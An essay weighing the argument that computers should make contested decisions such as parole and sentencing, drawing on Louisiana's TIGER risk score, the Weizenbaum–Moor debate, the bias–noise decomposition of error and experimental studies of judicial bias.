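# Should Computers Rather Than Human Judges Make Some Highly Contested Decisions? The Argument from Objectivity and Its Critics

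## What does it mean to let a computer decide, and who first raised the question?

Letting a computer make a contested decision means giving it the power to settle a case on which informed people disagree, either about the right outcome or about the values that should settle it. Such cases arise in parole, criminal sentencing and the allotment of scarce medical treatment. The usual argument in favour is that human judges can be influenced by motives and emotions they do not notice, while a computer has none. A judge here is anyone with authority to decide a case that affects others, in a court, a hospital or a public office. Critics raise objections about values, responsibility and what a society owes the person being judged. The dispute took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when hardly any machine could have done the work, but some governments now let computers do part of it.

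### A parole case

In September 2024, Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70, was preparing for a parole hearing in Louisiana, more than midway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. The hearing was cancelled because a computerised score called TIGER put him at moderate risk of reoffending, and a new state law kept anyone with a moderate or high score from pleading before the parole board, according to ProPublica's *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a “Moderate Risk”* (2025). TIGER takes no account of efforts at rehabilitation. ProPublica reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though some of them are ineligible for parole anyway. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest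 number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that TIGER's makers did not intend it for individual parole decisions and that no other state uses risk scores to shut people out of the parole process automatically.

If the score had been only advice, the board would have found "moderate risk" in Alexander's file and gone on to question him. The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look 'behind the curtain'* (2026) describes such a session, in which three board members asked men on a video link about accountability, rehabilitation and their plans for life outside, and announced their decisions on the spot. A prisoner at such a hearing can at least bring up something the score leaves out. An advisory score would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls an "open-loop" system, one that recommends a course of action the user may or may not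 follow. But the same entry reports the worry that an organisation may oblige its experts to follow a program's recommendation whatever they think of it, and the recommendation would then no longer really be advice.

Under a second arrangement, the computer's result stands unless a person sets it aside. Alexander's case would then have started with a refusal, and someone would have needed a reason to reopen it. Much depends on who can intervene and when. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, imagined a machine that gave its ruling as a number, positive if the plaintiff won and negative if the defendant did. A higher court could, as a matter of policy, review every result between −0.05 and 0.05, where the law was almost evenly balanced. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the ability to override a computer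 case by case from the ability to correct it through periodic reviews. Periodic reviews might help later prisoners but would have done little for Alexander that September.

Louisiana chose a third arrangement, in which the computer's result is final only when it goes against the prisoner. A prisoner with a high or moderate score cannot go before the board, while one with a low score can, though the board may still refuse release. The legislature made the score binding and can reverse that decision.

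The score was only partly responsible for the fall in releases. The board freed 185 prisoners in the first two years of Governor Jeff Landry's term, down from 858 in the two years before, and *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) describes the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. But Verite News also counted hearings, which fell from 1,785 to 714, so releases fell from about 48 per hundred hearings to about 26. Since the new rules had already screened out the prisoners with worse scores, the lower rate shows that the human judges, five of the seven by then Landry's appointees, had become stricter too.

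### Four kinds of procedure

People say "the computer decided" about procedures that have little in common. The simplest is a fixed formula, where somebody writes a rule and the machine applies it. The philosopher James Moor gave an example in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the machine has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority. Anyone with a list of hiring dates could check the result by hand, and whoever chose the rule made the real decision.

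A statistical risk score is a number computed from recorded facts about a person to predict an event such as rearrest. Its makers study people whose later history they know, find which facts went with the event, and give each fact a weight. A new person's score is the sum of the weights that apply to them, and cut-off points divide the scores into bands such as low, moderate and high. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) found in *Machine Bias* that such software was in use across the United States and that its results appeared in sentencing reports. TIGER is also a risk score, but Louisiana adds a fixed formula under which anyone rated moderate or high gets no hearing, and it was this formula that denied Alexander a hearing.

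A trained prediction model does more of the fitting itself than a risk score does, usually from many more facts, and the result can be too intricate for anyone to check by hand. The line between the two is blurred, and D'Amato's imaginary judge falls near it. Researchers would code thousands of reported cases, each with perhaps fifty facts, and mark each one +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant won. They would then use multiple regression, a statistical technique, to measure whether the facts of a new case lay closer to the winning or the losing clusters. D'Amato warned that unless the researchers removed irrelevant facts, the program might find that parties with a certain number of letters in their names tended to win, and count that in their favour. His machine also differs from a risk score in a way that matters for any claim to objectivity, because it uses past rulings to predict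 how a court would rule, whereas a risk score predicts what a person will do.

The newest kind is the large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Nobody has to reduce the case to fifty coded facts first, but it is hard to follow how the model gets from the file to the decision. David Berry, in *Judging Computation* (2024), attributes this partly to the hidden data behind such systems and partly to the difficulty of tracing the processing inside them.

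Any of these procedures can be used to give advice, to make decisions that a person can override, or to make final decisions. An objection to a secret risk score whose result is final may not apply to a published formula that a clerk can override.

### Weizenbaum's objection

The general worry about letting computers decide is older than the argument about judges. In 1964, the mathematician Norbert Wiener advised people to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave to the computer what belongs to it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later made judicial decisions a test case in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

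Weizenbaum came to the subject through DOCTOR, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing a patient's typed sentences as questions. His secretary had watched him build it and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Three doctors wrote that a computer system built for the purpose could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and the book is largely his answer to that enthusiasm.

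Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes even get them right, but unavoidably on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that people ought not to give them such tasks. The passage, which Berry quotes at length, also makes the milder claim that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them work that demands wisdom. The stronger claim would still hold if somebody built a wise computer, but the milder one would not. Both rest on a contrast that the Social Science Research Council's guide to *Computer Power and Human Reason* picks out, between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion that do not reduce to numbers.

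In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) summarized the book as a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked, since treating people as anonymous units is sometimes desirable, as in voting. One could say the same of blind marking in examinations. If anonymity is sometimes a form of respect, then knowing less about a person does not always make someone a worse judge.

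John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, criticized the second premise, and his hostile review led to an exchange of polemics in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denied ever having set a limit on machine intelligence. He claimed that a computer learns from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. He also said he would oppose machine therapy even if it cured patients, because lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and he feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who are both deaf and blind miss a great deal of ordinary experience and still arrive at a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

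It is a good example, but it proves less than McCarthy wanted. A deaf and blind person still has a body, grows up among other people and will die. The example shows that someone can understand human beings while lacking a good part of human experience, but not whether something could understand them while lacking all of it. In practice the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests, since McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and had no candidate program to defend.

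D'Amato objected instead to Weizenbaum's indifference to cost. He argued that most people cannot afford a psychotherapist, so their choice is between a machine and nothing. He admitted that this argument does not apply to the courts, where the parties do not pay the judge, and proposed starting with dry preliminary questions such as which court has jurisdiction. He thought criminal cases were the worst place to start, but Louisiana has started with decisions close to them.

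### Moor's reply

Moor, who taught at Dartmouth College, thought both sides were too confident. In his view, how well a computer can decide is mostly an empirical question, and for most kinds of decision there was not yet enough evidence to answer it. He drew three distinctions to clarify what evidence would count.

One concerns the word "decide". In the narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card during a trick. In the broad sense it includes the work that leads up to the choice: finding the options, weighing them and selecting one on that basis. People who say that computers cannot really decide usually mean the broad sense, and Moor answered them with Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach by a weighted sum,

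score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

in which each x measured some feature of the board and each w said how much that feature counted. It played many games, sometimes against itself, adjusted the weights and swapped features in and out. It began as a poor player and ended by beating a champion. That, for Moor, was deciding in the broad sense. He saw no need for consciousness either, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

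TIGER also turns recorded facts into a score, but it does not compare options. It barely decides in Moor's broad sense, yet Alexander still stayed in prison. Moor's second distinction, between the ability to decide and the power to decide, explains how this can happen. Many people may have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. People can also grant power to a machine without testing its ability to do the job.

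The third distinction is between clear and fuzzy standards. A bet on a horse falls under a clear standard, because the horse either wins or doesn't. After enough bets the gambler has a record, and if the record is good, it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. A professor's grades fall under a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count the "correct" grades, so to judge the professor we have to look at the reasons for each. Moor's example of a computer making decisions under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each stating what to conclude or do under certain conditions, and it could explain how it had reached its advice. Specialists disagreed about some cases, so no perfect score was possible. In a preliminary evaluation, they found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

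Most decisions lie between these extremes, and parole mixes the two. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again is a fairly clear question, but whether a man of 70 who has done what the board asked should go home is a fuzzy one. Louisiana uses an answer to the first question to rule out any consideration of the second.

Moor used these tools to criticize Weizenbaum, who had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, bound to decide on bases that do not fit. Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside may make better medical decisions for a community than anyone born in it, and a computer may be very good at treating infections though it never has one. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. It could mean the machine's internal workings or the justifications it gives, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always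 be unacceptable. Moor then rejected several blanket bans on computer decisions and reserved only the choice of basic goals and values for people.

I think Moor wins the argument about competence, but Weizenbaum had already granted that a computer might decide correctly. He worried most about what happens to people when something that cannot share their concerns decides their fate, and a record of good decisions does not resolve that worry. Moor's medical example also favours his case, because patients mostly want to recover and an outsider can see whether they do. A prisoner before a parole board wants release, but may also want someone to recognise that he has changed.

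Moor did address the harder cases in one respect. Where standards are fuzzy, the test is the quality of the reasons, and he thought it "at least conceivable" that a computer might one day justify its rulings with anything from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. Large language models can now write justifications of that kind in ordinary legal prose, at any length, so people can actually run the test, but the results have become harder to interpret. MYCIN's explanations cited the same rules that had produced its advice, so a physician who read them saw the actual grounds. A language model's written opinion may be excellent and still be a poor guide to why the model decided as it did. Human judges' opinions offer no guarantee either. D'Amato, writing about the courts of 1977, called judges "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results".

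## How does the argument from objectivity run?

D'Amato's complaint that judges are good at rationalizing their results becomes more serious if the judges believe their own rationalizations. The argument from objectivity assumes that they often do. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Contested decisions arouse motives and emotions in the people who make them.
2. These motives and emotions sway human judges without their noticing, so effort and good faith do not remove them.
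3. A computer has no motives or emotions.
4. A decision free of such influences is better than one they have swayed.
5. Therefore a computer, rather than a human judge, should make contested decisions.

The opening premise is hard to deny. A parole board member may pity a prisoner or fear the headlines if he kills someone after release.

The claim that judges do not notice matters more. A judge who knows she dislikes a defendant can withdraw from the case or try to allow for the feeling, but a judge who doesn't know will sincerely deny it, so her denial is poor evidence. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and one of the argument's best-known modern defenders, writes in the Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* that cognitive biases can strongly affect even people whose job is to avoid them. His main example is an error of thinking, giving too much weight to the current charge.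 If such errors are common enough, the case for the computer could survive even if emotion matters little.

However, a court can respond to hidden influences without handing the decision to a computer. It can remove names and photographs from the file, seat three judges instead of one, or allow an appeal, and each of these may weaken an influence that nobody has noticed. To justify using a computer, the argument has to show that it would do better than a court that has already tried these measures.

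A computer has no motives, but it can still be biased, because bias is error that leans in one direction on average. The program D'Amato warned about, which counted the letters in people's names, could have been biased without any hostility toward anyone. Promoters of legal AI say that algorithms can bring an unbiased approach to sentencing and bail, according to The Nation (2026), which doubts it. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, either because their inputs reflect it or because the outcomes they predict do. The people who choose the data, the goal and the cut-off points also have motives, as presumably did the legislators who made a moderate TIGER score disqualifying.

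The remaining claim is that a decision free of motives and emotions is better. People usually mean that it is more objective, but "objective" has several meanings.

### Five meanings of "objective"

The historian of science Lorraine Daston thinks our use of the word "objectivity" is "hopelessly but revealingly confused". In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, Daston (1992) points out that we apply it to truths, procedures and a person's manner, and that it is far from obvious what holding back one's emotions has to do with how things really are. People who call a judge objective may mean at least five things: that the judge is impartial between the parties, unemotional, consistent across cases, bound by rules, or correct.

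A procedure can have some of these qualities without the others. Tossing a coin is impartial and unemotional, but it may decide two identical cases differently. Refusing parole to everyone born in March would be consistent and unemotional, but absurd. A mother settling a quarrel between her children may be upset and still be fair to both. Proponents of the argument from objectivity tend to show that a computer is unemotional or consistent and then conclude that it is also impartial and correct.

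The history of the rule-bound meaning shows how objectivity in this sense can diverge from correctness. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, call it "mechanical objectivity" and trace it through scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that taught students what a typical liver or flower looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or idealized their specimens and were proud of the judgement this took. Their successors in the late nineteenth century distrusted their own judgement and preferred photographs and self-recording instruments. Machines offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will", and scientists saw a machine's inability to judge as an advantage. But a camera records whatever specimen is in front of it, which may not be the typical one an atlas is supposed to show. A court that replaces judgement with procedure takes a similar risk in unusual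 cases.

The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials accept that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarizes his view that quantification is a technology of distrust. Administrators who lack the standing to defend their experts' judgement turn to numbers that outsiders can check. Porter adds in an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, that the accountants and engineers he studied would have made adjustments and exceptions if critics had left them alone.

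He thinks the rules were more than a defence against critics. Where officials must follow them, "Nobody can make selfish choices or get special treatment." If a few welfare officials handed out benefits according to their own sense of need, they might respond to the suffering of people near them and neglect anyone who seemed different. This is a good argument for rules, even if they sometimes give the wrong answer. But it supports a published formula, which a clerk could apply as well as a computer, and not a model too intricate for anyone to check.

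### The dispassionate judge

The idea that the best judge would have no passions is much older than the computer. The philosopher Roderick Firth gave it an influential modern form in 1952. On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly. It is consistent, has no personal stake or passions, and is otherwise a normal person.

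A fixed formula has three of these qualities almost automatically, since it has no stake in the outcome, has no passions, and treats identical inputs identically. It falls far short on the rest. Firth's observer could be dispassionate and still judge well because it knew everything about everyone affected and could imagine what each of them was going through. TIGER had no information about what Calvin Alexander had done to reform himself. Without that knowledge and imagination, the ideal observer would be closer to indifferent than to wise.

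Other philosophers have objected to the ideal itself. Firth wrote that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe replies in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that it is then unclear how we could know the observer's reactions or why they should bind us. Ben-Moshe goes back to Adam Smith, whose *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes an "impartial spectator" who judges through sympathy. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of what they feel if we come to share it. We notice that other people judge us the same way, and that some of them are badly informed or have something to gain. So we learn to imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no particular connection with either side.

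Smith's spectator is impartial but still has feelings. Daston counts this as an early form of the modern ideal of escaping one's own point of view. She finds that ideal in moral philosophy and the theory of taste well before natural scientists took it up in the mid-nineteenth century. If Smith was right, a judge can be impartial and still feel emotion, so the premise that decisions are better without emotion needs further support.

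Critics have given different reasons for wanting a judge with feelings. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral judge must be passionate, partly because passion supplies the motive to act. That reason matters less for a court than for someone deciding how to live, because a court's orders take effect whether or not anyone feels motivated by them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a reason that also applies to courts, which is that emotions involve "an awareness of value or importance". For example, a board member's pity for a nearly blind man of 70 may lead her to ask what crime he could still commit.

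A defender of the computer can answer that the formula could include eyesight. It could, once somebody had noticed that eyesight mattered, but the next prisoner's case will depend on something else. On the other hand, the same board member may feel as much pity for a prisoner who merely cries easily. Emotions can inform a judgement or distort it, and the judge who feels them may not be able to tell which. The argument would be safer if it claimed only that decisions are better without distortion, but to use that version we need some way of measuring distortion.

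### Bias and noise

The usual measure of error divides it into bias and noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise* (2021), explain the difference with teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots are biased, landing close together but well to one side of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots are noisy, landing all over the target.

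Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, just as someone looking at the back of a target can see how far the shots have scattered without seeing the bull's-eye. Kahneman and his co-authors mention a study of American asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. This gap shows that luck played a large part, even if we don't know who deserved asylum.

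Where there is a right answer, the two parts add up to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between each judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they spread around their own average.

If the right sentence in a case is 4 years, and five judges working alone would give 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years, their average is 5 and their bias is 1. The sentences lie 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 years from that average, and the squares of these distances average 4, which is noise². The errors, measured from the right answer, are −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their squares average 5, which equals bias² (1) plus noise² (4), as the equation requires. Two formulas can now be compared, one that always gives 6 years in this case and one that always gives 7.

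| Procedure | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error | Average size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 years |
| Formula giving 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 years |
| Formula giving 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 years |

The formula that gives 6 has twice the judges' bias but less total error, because it has no noise. The formula that gives 7 has much more total error than the judges. The argument from objectivity depends on whether the computer's total error is lower than the judges', so neither bias nor perfect consistency in the computer is enough to settle it.

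The totals depend on how we count errors. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the single 8-year sentence accounts for 16 of the judges' 25 points. If we count errors in years without squaring them, the judges do better than the formula that gives 6, missing by 1.8 years on average rather than 2. Squaring also gives a year too many in prison the same weight as a year too few. Defendants might well disagree with that, since the formula would keep each of them in prison two years too long, while the judges' sentences are too long by only one year on average. Someone has to make a moral decision about how to weigh such errors before doing the arithmetic.

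Averaging the five judges' sentences would also beat both formulas. The court would impose 5 years, with a squared error of 1, because averaging removes the scatter and leaves the bias. The judges would have to write down their answers before talking, because whoever speaks first can sway the rest, a danger that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, takes from *Noise*. Using five judges for every case would be expensive, which is a separate objection from lack of objectivity.

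The comparison so far assumed that the right sentence was 4 years. For someone who thinks it is 3 years, the judges' mean squared error is 8 and that of the formula giving 6 years is 9, so the judges are more accurate. With these numbers, the ranking changes at 3.5 years. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the judges and the formula but reach opposite conclusions about which should decide, because they differ by a year about what the crime deserves.

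*Noise* itself accepts this limit. Hai-Jew quotes its statement that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error presupposes a true value. *Noise* still treats noise as undesirable where the goal is a trade-off between values, and an obvious reason to agree is that the same case should not get 2 years in one courtroom and 8 in the next. But that reason supports every consistent formula equally, including one that gives 20 years in both courtrooms.

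Noise also includes more than the effects of hidden emotion. The book distinguishes between judges who are harsher than their colleagues overall, judges who react differently to particular kinds of case, and individual judges who vary from one occasion to another. Mood and tiredness help explain the last of these. But a judge who is consistently severe because she believes in retribution also adds to the noise, even if she is calm and knows exactly what she is doing. A computer that eliminated all noise would eliminate the influence of her considered view of punishment as well as the influence of a colleague's bad mood.

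The argument therefore needs an agreed right answer. But judges are most likely to have strong feelings about cases that raise painful questions of value, and people are least likely to agree on the right answer in those cases.

### The modern defence and its critics

Modern defenders mostly rely on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should ask whether digital algorithms would work better than the human "algorithms" now in use, not whether they are perfect. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* makes the same point through satire, describing a world in which algorithms have always made the decisions and reckless innovators want to bring in humans, whose minds are black boxes and whose explanations cannot be trusted. The satire works because people often hold new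 machines to standards they have never applied to judges.

Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment and reduces error, and that they can also counteract cognitive biases because they use no mental shortcuts. The claim about noise holds for a fixed formula but is less secure for a large language model, which may give different answers to the same file on different runs. Sunstein told Thought Economics that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

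Drawing largely on a study of bail decisions in New York, he writes in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that superior algorithms are "usually not spectacularly superior", because much of human life is hard for anyone to predict. A small gain in accuracy can still matter a great deal across thousands of cases, but other considerations can outweigh it more easily than they could a large gain.

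Sunstein also leaves an important part of the decision to people. A bail algorithm estimates who will flee or commit a crime, and officials choose how many people to detain to gain how much safety. He sees it as an advantage that the algorithm makes that choice explicit. His later book *Imperfect Oracle*, discussed in an episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, is also concerned with when people should insist on deciding for themselves. This position is more modest than the conclusion that a computer should make contested decisions, because the computer only makes the forecast and people settle the disputed question of values.

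Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), attack what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the general claim that machines will decide better because human beings decide badly. They accept that human beings often decide badly, but object that a machine's decision is a different kind of thing, not a human decision with the bias removed. It relies on facts that are easy to count and neglects the rest. Whether a defendant is guilty can have a correct answer, but the proper length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the chance of another crime but can't settle how much that chance should count, and people tend to stop asking that question once they have a number. Solove and Matsumi borrow a comparison with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. An algorithm similarly contains its designers' choices,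 though few people think to look for them there.

They also defend human inconsistency. They argue that a prejudiced official affects only the cases he handles, while a prejudiced algorithm repeats its error in every case, and that varied decisions may reflect real disagreement in society. This is persuasive about hiring, where an applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another. It is less persuasive about prison, because a defendant cannot look for a more lenient judge, and his outcome depends on which one he happens to get. A uniform error is also easier to find, and a legislature can correct it for everyone at once.

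Some people would avoid the dispute by letting the computer advise and a human judge decide. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Better Together Argument" and also doubt it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consult a risk score because it gave "more complete information", but required warnings about the score's limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later gave the same warnings to participants in an experiment and found no significant effect on their decisions. Perhaps the participants had already allowed for the score's weaknesses. But Solove and Matsumi cite other studies in which people deferred to automated systems and overlooked their errors. If judges do the same, a computer meant to advise may in effect decide many cases.

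Solove and Matsumi also claim that machines cannot currently make value judgements. They wrote this for a November 2023 symposium, and it fits risk scores better than current language models, which can argue at length about retribution and mercy. Their point about sentencing does not depend on this claim. If people do not agree on how long a sentence should be, a computer that chooses one favours some views over others, however well it argues. The same is true of a human judge, so the disagreement is not in itself a reason to prefer the human.

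## How far do unnoticed motives and emotions sway human judges?

According to the argument from objectivity, motives and emotions sway human judges without their noticing. To test this, researchers must show that something irrelevant to the case changed decisions, and that it did so by affecting the judge's mind rather than, for example, the court's timetable. They cannot put judges in a bad mood before real hearings, so they either search court records for chance events that resemble an experiment or ask judges to decide invented cases. Patterns in court records may have other explanations, and judges deciding invented cases know that no real defendant will be affected.

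### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence comes from two Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Most concerned parole, and the rest smaller requests such as the removal of a tracking device. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. The pattern appeared for all eight judges and held when the researchers controlled for the gravity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and plans for rehabilitation. Board members and lawyers who answered a survey were unaware of the pattern.

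Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easiest answer, refusing the prisoner's request. Refusals took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for approvals, and the written rulings were about half as long. The researchers did not measure hunger, and the number of cases since the break predicted the rulings better than the number of minutes. But the study became famous as proof that hungry judges are harsh. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found that writers on law and AI repeatedly cited it as a reason to bring in machines.

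The finding depends on the cases being heard in an arbitrary order. After obtaining data on 227 more decisions and interviewing lawyers, a panel judge, and prison and court staff, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) concluded in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and their chances were worse anyway. The board also tried to finish with one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not say how much of it remained.

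Another objection would apply even if the order were random. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and does not want to start a case that will run over. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge like this who never tires and makes no mistakes, using the average times from the real hearings. In the simulation 36% of requests deserved approval. Only 12% of those were short enough to fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46% of the requests that deserved refusal. Among the cases the judge would still hear, the share of approvals is therefore

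(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13,

or 13% instead of 36%. The longer cases wait until after the break, which pushes up the approval rate there.

The simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the real judges had no such information beforehand. Even when the simulated judge had no foresight, Glöckner still got a drop of about 15 points, largely because he copied the original researchers' practice of leaving out the last 5% of each session. He concluded that such planning could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. Planning could not easily explain why the first prisoners of the morning did so well.

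The size of the effect made other readers suspicious. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the usual spread of the scores, and call the result d. A d of 0.8 is considered large, and the parole effect has a d of about 2. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, compared it with the largest effects psychologists have recorded, which are nearly true by definition, and argued that no plausible mental mechanism is that strong. Laboratory evidence for the proposed mechanism, that mental effort depletes self-control, is also weak. Glöckner cites an attempt by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, to reproduce this finding. They got a d of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. An effect may still exist, though, even if it is much smaller than first reported.

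New data from Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) point that way. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, they collected 804 further rulings from the same setting and found that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. They controlled for lawyers in several ways, tested some of Glöckner's predictions, and concluded that neither lawyers nor time management was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The two papers also give different accounts of how cases were ordered. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when a prisoner's lawyer arrived, whereas the 2025 paper reports that officials said the prison service set it at random. This discrepancy is a problem because the critics' main complaint was about the order.

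Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports the effect among bank credit officers, whose cases arrived through a software queue in effectively random order. But Meier and colleagues mention a study of American asylum judges in which applicants heard earlier in the day did worse, the opposite of the Israeli pattern. Tiredness may well cause judges to deny some prisoners parole, but the fall to almost zero should not be used to estimate how many.

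### Dice and birthdays

Experiments avoid the problem of case order, because the researcher decides who sees what. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave lawyers a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The lawyers determined the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice, which were loaded to give either 3 or 9 months, and wrote the number on their questionnaires. Each lawyer said whether the demand was too low, too high or right, and then passed sentence. Those who had rolled 9 gave about 8 months on average, and those who had rolled 3 gave about 5. Yet 79% of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision.

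These lawyers were juniors with some courtroom experience (Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*), though popular retellings often describe them as veteran judges. In a companion experiment, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years in the profession. They were told plainly that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, yet they still gave longer sentences when the demand was higher. Other experiments replaced the dice with a journalist's question or a heckler in the courtroom, with similar results. Experienced judges were swayed as much as juniors and differed only in feeling surer of their sentences.

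Psychologists call this anchoring, and the finding has held up better than the parole study. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. People who saw a number gave answers 0.58 standard deviations closer to it, on average, than people who saw none. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 72% of people who see a high number will answer above the average of those who see none. The true figure may be lower, because there were signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. The paper also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers all of psychology, also finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one, or none, when people come across a number without having to compare anything with it. A prosecutor's demand, which the judge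 has to consider, may therefore sway the judge even if a number on the courtroom wall does not.

Some errors of this kind appear in actual sentencing decisions. Campbell (2023) compared Pennsylvania offenders sentenced just before their 20th birthdays with those sentenced just after. The two groups should hardly differ, but the older one was 3.5 percentage points more likely to be locked up. Campbell looked for a deliberate reason and found none. The most likely explanation is that people pay more attention to the first digit of an age than to the second, so 20 seems much older than 19.

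These studies are good evidence that irrelevant things influence judges without their knowledge. But the argument from objectivity is that emotion distorts judges' decisions. Its best experimental support comes from errors in handling numbers, such as being influenced by a dice roll, which involve neither motives nor emotions.

### Sympathy, race and football

In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie tested whether emotion influences rulings in experiments with more than 1,800 American judges. In one case, judges had to decide whether a foreigner who had tampered with his travel papers had committed forgery. Some judges read that he had come to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, and others that he was a killer working for a drug cartel. His reasons for coming had no bearing on the legal question, but judges were more likely to rule against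 the killer. In *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), a survey of experiments on judges, Engel cites this work as evidence that emotions affect how judges evaluate a case. He also reports that judges who received complete case materials responded strongly to irrelevant personal facts about a defendant.

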